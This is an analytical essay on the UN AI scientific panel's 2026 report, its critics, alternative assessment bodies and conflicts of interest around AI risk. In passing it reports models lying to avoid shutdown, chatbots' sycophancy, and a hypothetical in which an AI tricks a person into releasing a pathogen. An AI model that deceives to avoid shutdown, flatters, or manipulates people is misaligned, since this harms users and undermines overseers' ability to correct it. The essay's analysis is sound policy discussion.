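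The panel never mentions human extinction, and it neither defines "catastrophe" nor gives a probability of one. A person with the dismissive view could probably accept the panel's "may". But the panel does not acknowledge, as both editions of the International AI Safety Report did, that some experts find loss of control implausible. It lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment, and chemical and biological misuse, but not loss of control. The panel calls these areas examples, so the omission is not a claim of certainty. Still, many researchers would put the likelihood of losing control near the top of such a list.

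The panel does record disagreement on other subjects. It reports that economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It explains which assumptions produce the difference. It also notes that some experts link recent election interference to AI and others dispute the link.

The panel separates the technology from access, adoption and diffusion, and uses the electrification of factories to illustrate the delay between a technology and its spread, much as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*. The chapter on AI agents, by contrast, could come from someone with the catastrophic view. The panel doesn't ask whether the slow spread described in one chapter would limit the danger described in the other. That question is close to the crux of the dispute, and a page on it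 would have been more useful to both sides than the benchmark scores.

On catastrophic risk, the panel fell short of its mandate as the panel itself describes it, which is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements". Under the resolution, however, it only has to synthesise and analyse existing research.

It is also unclear whether all 40 members accept every finding. The panel's disclaimer says the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom is expected to endorse every point, but at the launch Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer would hardly be needed if every member accepted every finding. If some do not, readers cannot tell which findings are in doubt, because the panel prints no dissenting notes of the kind that Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, added to the interim International AI Safety Report.

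Ressa also said that members from so many backgrounds "build toward the center" to reach agreement, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) likewise describes a deliberately cautious approach. This guards against alarmism, but it can also exclude outcomes that only a minority of experts take seriously, however bad those outcomes would be. Someone with the catastrophic view could therefore regard the report as too mild by design. Ressa more or less agreed, calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

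The co-chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves. In the United Nations press release, Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. She and Bengio also issued a joint message expressing deep concern about the race for competitive advantage, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. In his interview with Transformer, Bengio had kept his own views separate from the safety report. But here he and Ressa spoke as co-chairs on the day of publication, so readers could easily mistake their opinions for the panel's.

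### The Umeå critique

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel asks for trust without showing how it reached its conclusions. They do not doubt the members' integrity, and they want the panel to work. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

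They argue first that the panel smoothed over disagreement, though disagreement is normal among 40 experts from many fields and worth showing. They are right about the panel's treatment of catastrophic risk, but what it wrote about economics and elections shows that their charge is too broad. Their remedies are sensible in either case. They want the panel to explain what counts as consensus, publish records of its deliberations and state how strong the evidence is for each position. Britain had asked for some of this in February.

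Their second complaint is that the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why, and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. The text only partly supports this. Of the eight themes in the main findings, two, on measuring capabilities and on agents, deal mostly with the safety of advanced systems. The rest cover the concentration of AI in a few firms, unequal access, the conditions for useful adoption, disinformation and human rights. The summary also describes child abuse imagery, deepfakes and deaths linked to flattering chatbots before it discusses catastrophic risk.

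But the panel says only that it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and never explains how it picked them, so a reader who disagrees with the ranking has no reasoning to examine. Tucker and colleagues observe that the emphasis on catastrophe matches the research of some prominent members. Similarly, the long passages on disinformation match Ressa's career.

Their point about sources is harder to answer. The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, but it also relies on company material, for example on how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds old software flaws. It does not explain how it took the source into account. Any assessment of the newest models would face this problem, because outsiders rarely have the access to check such claims. But the panel could at least have marked which findings depend on a developer's own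 claims.

Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments filter the panel's text. The UN says on a web page that nobody reviews or approves the findings, which resolves most of that uncertainty, though a rule would be more reassuring.

The panel also depends on the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurances of safety rest largely on developers' goodwill. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants at a July 2026 discussion saw views of AI risk converging, partly because the panel's report and the Safety Report covered the same issues. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence because the panel draws on the Safety Report and the same scientist helps to lead both.

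### Does the definition of AI take a side?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the panel's first step, its definition of AI. Salvaggio compares it with earlier official definitions and finds that references to the people who make AI have gradually disappeared.

| Definition | Wording | Where people appear |
|---|---|---|
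| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | They set the goals and design the system |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Nowhere |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Implied by "designed" |
| UN panel, 2026 | "perceive, learn and act" | Nowhere, and goals have gone too |

Salvaggio thinks this wording affects the rest of the report. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. He replies that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened the habit, and that executives then released them. When the panel describes models lying to avoid being shut down, he answers that developers had given them prompts that did not rule out lying as a way to reach the goal. He thinks Bengio's concern with existential risk influenced the definition. He also thinks that people who warn about AI and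 people who promote it both treat the system as the only thing worth watching, and that this suits the companies.

Salvaggio is right about the definition, but he exaggerates when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The panel states that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. His comparison with the OECD definition also weakens the case against Bengio, because the OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed.

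Even so, the wording matters for neutrality, because experts disagree, as Field found, over whether to think of AI as a tool or an agent. A system that can "perceive, learn and act" sounds more like an agent. The OECD's original wording, in which humans set the objectives, sounds more like a tool, and people with the catastrophic view doubt that a trained system will keep those objectives. Perhaps no one-sentence definition would satisfy both groups, but the panel could have printed two and explained what depends on the choice.

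### Speed, and advice that the panel says it does not give

Before the panel had any members, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, predicted that it would be too slow. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) argued that representative bodies that work by consensus cannot keep up with a technology that changes so fast. It also doubted whether one initiative could pursue both world-class research and the UN's development goals, and pointed out that the UN cannot enforce anything. (That last point concerns the governments' meetings more than a panel that only summarises research.)

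The prediction was wrong about speed. The panel published four months after its first meeting, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports. But it saved some of that time by doing less checking before publication. The panel says wider consultation with outside experts will follow publication, and the report contains small errors. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the starting year, and limits the claim to the United States.

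The panel also kept its promise not to prescribe policy less well than its members suggest. They write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, not just individual pieces of content. They call a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for talks between AI developers and governments. Anyone who shares Marc Andreessen's view of regulation would read these statements as recommendations, and would notice that the last one favours the panel's own institution.

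No member of the panel appears to have answered Tucker and colleagues or Salvaggio in print. The closest thing to a reply came at the launch briefing, a week before the first critique. Bengio defended the refusal to make recommendations by distinguishing truth from preferences, saying that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". By that standard, the panel should have cut the passages on legal incentives and a UN platform. He also said that AI is "not some God-given thing" but something humans develop under rules and incentives they can change, which is close to what Salvaggio wanted the panel to say.

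Asked about urgency, Bengio said researchers are divided. Some think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of one, but accepted that companies' progress could stall as soon as the following month. Others expect exponential progress to continue. He called himself agnostic about forecasts that AI could be improving itself within two years. The panel's list of "possible" trajectories runs from today's agents to self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration", but omits a plateau. Including Bengio's answer would have addressed part of the complaint that the panel smooths over disagreement to present a consensus.

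### How the Geneva dialogue received the report

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its report there. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

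Tanner and colleagues describe a polite reception. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States had voted against the panel's members but sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

The clearest division in Geneva was over priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue is closer to the governments' view. In the extract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two areas of agreement are AI's promise for development, provided that countries build capacity, and the gaps in computing power, data and skills. CADE's list of recurring themes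 adds human rights, children and international cooperation, but not loss of control. The panel's warnings about catastrophe probably caused little argument because many delegations had come to discuss other issues.

At the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought the report had usefully extended the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and could not see what would follow. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until February 2029.

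Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers were gathering partners elsewhere. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

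## Could academies, government institutes or professional societies do the job?

Both international reports depend on governments that can withdraw, and Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. Other institutions could assess AI risk under different arrangements. Science academies have judged contested technologies for decades, government AI institutes can test models before release, and professional societies represent researchers. They differ in who appoints the experts, who funds the work, what evidence they can see, and which side trusts the result.

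### How the US National Academies choose a committee

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private bodies that advise the American government under a charter from 1863. Existing members elect new ones. When a government agency wants advice, it usually pays for a study, and the Academies appoint a committee to write it.

The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Office of Research Integrity, 1997) requires the Academies to publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint, and to let the public comment. Appointments are provisional during the 20-day comment period (National Academies, *Provide Comments on a Project*). The committee discusses its own balance and conflicts of interest at its first meeting, and the Academies can still change the membership afterwards.

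The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) is stricter about financial interests than about opinions. People may not serve on a study committee if they have a financial interest that the study could directly and predictably affect, or if they work for a company that has one. The Academies make exceptions only when they can't find anyone else with the necessary expertise, and they must disclose each exception. People with strong opinions may serve if they remain open to learning something that would change their minds, but the Academies may add members with contrasting views. Members must also disclose any public position they have taken on the central issues in the past five years.

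Under these rules Dario Amodei could hardly join a study of extinction risk, because he runs a company whose value the findings might affect. Bengio probably could, but he would have to disclose that he signed the statement on extinction, and the Academies might then look for someone with views like Arvind Narayanan's. It would be harder to include someone who rejects the question, as Emily Bender does, because the Academies expect members to work towards a consensus on their assigned task.

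The procedure hasn't protected the Academies from complaints. POGO (2021), a watchdog group, objected that they ignore any asset worth less than $15,000. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, argued in its *NASEM Committee Procedural Comment* that the Academies may not solicit nominees from the agency that sponsors a review, and wanted a new study director for a review of formaldehyde. The Animal Welfare Institute points out in *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* that 10 of the 13 people on a committee about primate research had used animals in their work. But these critics could argue from written rules, whereas the UN panel had none when governments voted on its members.

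### A catastrophic claim before a committee

The National Academies have already assessed part of the case for catastrophic AI risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biology, which the Academies published in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The twelve committee members included employees of Microsoft and of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the statement on extinction, the Center for AI Safety, spoke at the committee's first meeting but was not a member.

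The committee asked how much AI tools trained on biological data add to what a malicious biologist could already do, and whether they could lead to an epidemic or pandemic. According to the National Academies' summary, it found that existing tools could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. The tools might predict some of the features that make an existing pathogen more dangerous, though scarce data limited them. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would also still have to make the organism in a laboratory, which the tools did not necessarily make easier.

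The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of forecasting when this would change. Officials would watch for particular datasets and abilities, and run a further check when one appeared. For example, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would test whether AI models could use those links to design a more dangerous virus. This is a promising method for a neutral forum, because people can agree on what would worry them without agreeing on how likely it is. One committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

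One of the findings soon needed qualifying, because in September 2025 a team released the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. The team included Brian Hie, whom the committee had hired to write its background paper on AI models. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria, not people. The team used a known virus as a template, so the genomes were not designed entirely from scratch. Even so, *From prompts to genomes* notes that the more a designed sequence differs from its known relatives, the less those relatives reveal about it, which makes safety assessment more important.

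The result also came close to one of the committee's triggers, AI models that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". The committee wanted the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute to run the strategy. The institute has since changed its name twice and stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether anyone has checked.

The study did not end the dispute. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still described some experts who fear misuse and others who play down what AI can do in biology. On 5 November the White House nevertheless required anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. Someone who thinks an AI-designed pandemic very unlikely can still support such checks.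 The Academies had called this screening an important checkpoint that needed more research, and AI companies and biologists had asked Congress to make it mandatory.

The study worked as well as it did because its question was limited to specialised biological tools. The committee did not have to judge Thomas Larsen's scenario, in which a much smarter system tricks a human into releasing a pathogen. Loss of control would be harder to break down into questions that laboratory evidence can answer.

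It was also slow, appearing about 17 months after Biden's order. The Academies have a quicker format, the rapid expert consultation, in which a few specialists write about a narrow topic without making policy recommendations. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) describes one from June 2026, paid for by a private family fund. That consultation predicts that AI will help attackers first and perhaps defenders later. But the Academies attribute the discussion in these papers to their authors alone, so the papers lack the authority of a balanced committee.

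### What the British and American institutes can see

An academy committee has to ask companies for evidence about unreleased models. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 partly to get that evidence directly. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies granted this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The two governments fund the institutes and decide what they work on.

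Both governments changed their institutes' remits in 2025. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on national security and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This gave people who mainly worry about discrimination by existing systems less reason to follow its work. The change mattered less to people with the catastrophic view, because the institute kept studying dangerous capabilities and human control of AI.

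In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. These changes brought the official position closer to Marc Andreessen's view of regulation, although the centre still tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Neither side would have chosen the term. People with the catastrophic view use it for a future system far more capable than humans, and need to distinguish such a system from a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that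 assume one is coming.

The centre's independence has suffered. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

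Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a company. In October Scale AI published a chemistry test that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale ran about 30 leading models on them and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised the potential for harm. This evidence is useful, but it came from a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith", and the same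 applies to tests that a government does not publish.

The British institute has been steadier, though its government's campaign for the Manchester Compact ties it to one side of the argument over international rules. Government institutes probably have the best evidence on what new models can do, but they are badly placed to judge a dispute about whether governments should act.

### A survey and a conference

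Professional societies answer to researchers. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the oldest, published a report on the future of AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel that wrote chapters on 17 topics and surveyed the research community. The survey drew 475 responses, about two thirds from academics.

Of these respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. While 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of general intelligence, 70% opposed halting research on it until researchers could fully control such systems. Someone with the dismissive view could cite the 76% and 70% figures, and someone with the catastrophic view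 could cite the 77%. Because the respondents chose to take part and AI has advanced a great deal since they answered, the figure on scaling is best read as a record of their opinion at the time. The survey also doesn't show whether they had good grounds for their beliefs.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants a professional body to go further and build scientific consensus. NeurIPS is the largest AI conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the first full International AI Safety Report, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks the Safety Report is the best summary available but that nobody has a process for forming a consensus.

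He suggests three cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference, which could show whether argument changes anyone's mind. As subjects, he proposes which safety tests to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover, neither of which requires anyone to take a position on extinction. Biden's order, for instance, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk.

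Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already forms consensus through peer review, accepts papers on subjects such as copyright and licensing, and has often widened its scope. The second is that the field is too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that opponents can still agree on better measurement or on a way to reduce uncertainty. For example, experts on both sides of the argument over openly released models largely accept that the question is how much risk a release adds to what already exists, though they disagree about the amount.

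The second reply is persuasive for technical questions, but less so for catastrophic risk. Bommasani himself notes that seeking consensus in climate reports can push out extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His process would therefore be weakest on the question that divides the two sides.

He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and that its leadership has industry ties. He thinks organisers can manage this as they manage conflicts in paper review, but a conference cannot give up its sponsors as easily as a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else. He judges legitimacy by whether scientists take part and find it easy to do so. David Cash and his colleagues use a broader test, which also requires people outside the field to find the process fair, and a critic of industry influence such as Bender probably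 would not.

### The case for several bodies

If each candidate has a different weakness, several could share the work. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) made this case in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University held in July 2024. They argue that people want conflicting qualities in an assessment. A narrow report on advanced AI annoys countries that care more about sharing in the benefits, but a broad one takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research excludes company data, which is often the most current. Governments are more likely to use a report they helped write, but their involvement slows it down and can weaken the findings.

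Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved. A permanent body outside the UN would publish a yearly report on advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text. They rated three possible hosts for the yearly report, including the International Science Council, a nongovernmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies.

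| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The "strong" rating for the institutes now looks too generous. Pouget and colleagues reasoned that a small group of friendly countries doing technical work was unlikely to fall out dramatically, but a change of government in Washington disrupted one of its main members. Their suggestion that institutes pass company data to scientists, after removing commercial secrets, looks sounder because it would use the institutes' access without asking them to settle the dispute.

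The UN then set up a yearly report led by scientists, which is roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had warned that this might dilute the material on AI risk and still fail to win governments' support. The worry about dilution looks wrong so far, since critics complained that the panel stressed catastrophe too much. The worry about governments' support looks better founded, since the United States voted against the panel's members.

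An Oxford plan would have given governments a limited say over the UN report. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government, and a council of 40 elected countries. The experts' draft would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to change the wording. Any country on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and if the council could not reach consensus, the final report would need two thirds of the votes. A single government could not block a sentence, as it can in the UN's climate panel. But if every country voted, 27 could rewrite a scientific finding and 14 could stop the whole report.

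Recorded dissent would have improved the panel's report, which prints none. But it would have served countries better than the two sides of this dispute, because advisory councils for industry and for civil society could add footnotes only if their members were unanimous. A civil society council that included both Bender's allies and David Krueger's would rarely be unanimous about extinction. Morse and colleagues also want the experts to include "all credible positions". Heidy Khlaaf would not count predictions of extinction among these, so the experts would have to settle part of the dispute before describing it.

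A newer effort starts from practical measures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a steering committee of academics, a Singaporean official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it. A person who fears loss of control would want all of these, and so might someone who sees agents as ordinary software that makes mistakes. Such agreement is worth having, but it leaves open whether these measures would be enough for much more capable systems.

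Having several bodies do the job could also make the divide worse. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts, usually healthy in research, can fragment a consensus. The American government backs neither international report, but according to AP, Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. If that report is reassuring, each side will have an official document to cite.

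The bodies can also share members. Bengio sits on the Singapore steering committee too, so agreement between that group and the two international reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement would be more convincing if two bodies with different members and funders answered the same question, using the same definition of catastrophe. They could start with the Academies' if-then list, because each body could publish its triggers before anyone knew which models would meet them.

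## Can a panel be independent of AI companies and campaign donors?

Two panels can have entirely different members and still depend on the same companies. Outside interests can influence an assessment through the experts' employers, the sponsors who pay for the work, and evidence that only AI developers can produce. Each side in the dispute over catastrophic risk suspects that money has shaped the other's opinions, and each can point to real ties.

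An expert's tie to an AI company or campaign donor is a conflict of interest if it could bias the expert's judgement, or look as if it could. Such a conflict does not prove that the judgement is biased, though people who argue about AI panels often treat it as if it did.

### Employers, sponsors and evidence

Oweke counted four of the UN panel's 40 members at large American technology firms, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their posts. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. But Oweke's count leaves out at least five other members who co-founded or help manage businesses that work on AI, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing in Spain and Vukosi Marivate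 of Lelapa AI in South Africa.

The same list identifies Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also records Ukraine's objection that he helped to manage the bank. His tie to the bank is real, but he runs only part of its AI work.

Posts on the United Nations panel are unpaid, according to the *Open Call for Candidates*, so every member needs an income from somewhere else. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. That would rule out orders from an employer, but employees usually know what would embarrass their employer without being told.

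Sponsorship is harder to measure because sponsors often don't publish amounts. The UN panel has named three governments and one private fund as donors without saying how much they gave. Sponsors other than companies can also have a stake in the result. In the 1970s, an American nuclear regulator paid for the best-known study of whether reactors were safe.

Companies have the most influence over the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A company that ran ten safety tests and published eight could therefore influence an assessment without employing or paying anyone involved in it. Selective publication could make the risk look smaller or larger, since a frightening result can also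 advertise a model's power.

Industry money also affects which research exists for a panel to summarise. Oweke points out that companies fund much of AI research, which skews it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. He adds that some firms with staff on the panel have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable findings.

### The charge of regulatory capture

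Regulatory capture happens when companies turn regulation to their own advantage, such as by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Accusations of it became prominent again on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), a column for Axios. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to have power to block training or release.

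David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called this obvious "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints the column, quotes him as arguing that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His economic reasoning is sound. Anthropic could easily afford a hypothetical $5 million audit, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank would have to close.

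Sacks had been making the accusation for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that supports him, collects his remarks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. But in May 2025 he had said that superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", though hyped to a level for which there was no evidence. He disputes how serious and how close the danger is, and what to do about it, without calling it impossible.

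The suspicion extends beyond Sacks's allies. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), published by the mainstream politics site Political Wire, quoted the Axios column and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

One reply, from VandeHei and Allen, is that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. This explains why a law might cover small models, but it strengthens Sacks's point about cost, because the expense would fall on the firms he wants to protect. The other reply is to limit the law to new frontier models, which Amodei's plan targets. That would meet much of Sacks's objection but leave the downloadable models uncovered. Supporters of regulation can't fully rely on both replies, because the first justifies covering small models and the second exempts them.

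Another reply is that the plan would hurt the companies that propose it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay is a real but modest setback, and the company itself reported it. A leading company also loses less from a delay if the law delays its rivals too. So the delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, but he could also have a commercial motive.

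Proof that warnings of catastrophe had a commercial motive would not show whether they were true. Sprinkler manufacturers lobby for stricter fire codes, but fire is still a real danger. A commercial motive explains some warnings much better than others. According to Axios, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their employers' profits. A commercial motive also doesn't explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sells no AI, wants the whole industry to stop.

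### Philanthropists and campaign donors

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site Hot Air, alleges that the outside auditors in Amodei's plan would come from institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors, its founders' relatives and the effective altruism movement. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

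Some ties between AI companies and donors to work on AI risk are public. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large investment round and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had also invested. Both men are major donors to research on AI risk. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has supported the Center for AI Safety, the organiser of the 2023 statement on extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio helps to run, started that year with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

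None of this shows that funders control evaluators, since Hot Air offers no document in which a donor or investor tells an evaluator what to find. Tallinn was also paying for research on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. Bengio has a more immediate problem of appearances, because he helps lead both international assessments while his nonprofit has taken money from an investor in one of the companies they assess.

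Donors can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. If they mostly fund people who already take the catastrophic view, more of those people will have time to write papers, sit on panels and answer journalists. A reader who counts experts will then overestimate how many researchers hold that view. The same is true of industry grants to people who think AI is mostly useful.

People who hold the catastrophic view suspect, in turn, that doubt about AI risk serves firms that want no rules. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that backs the kind of start-up he says regulation would hurt. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic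 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

Such donations help elect the politicians who decide whether to fund a panel, whom to nominate to it and whether to act on its findings, but they don't pay for scientific assessments. They also don't reliably show what a donor thinks. Brockman helped start a fund that opposes strict rules, and 15 months later he co-wrote the OpenAI memo of November 2026 that called for shared limits on superintelligence.

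Nobody has shown that researchers doubt the risk of extinction because companies pay them to. Emily Bender is one of the industry's harshest critics, and researchers who stress present harms mostly want more regulation, which Andreessen's fund would be very unlikely to pay for.

### What is alleged about the UN panel, and what is shown

The UN panel needed donors from the start. The General Assembly had told Secretary-General António Guterres to support it "within existing resources". According to a United Nations transcript, a South African journalist pointed out to him that there were no resources, and he replied that there would be many possibilities of finding funding. In its July 2026 report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charity founded by the family of eBay's creator, for money and help in kind, and says it could not have done its work without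 them.

Tucker and colleagues noted what was missing. The report gives no amounts, no conditions, no split between money and help in kind, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" but a reason to ask for itemised disclosure. They also saw an irony in a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms while three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for it. (Their own laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, which they disclosed.)

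On 25 September Ahmed made a stronger claim in Byline Times, a British investigative newspaper. He alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI giants it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Acknowledging a conflict means accepting that a tie could matter, which is less than admitting that a donor changed a finding or that a member acted improperly.

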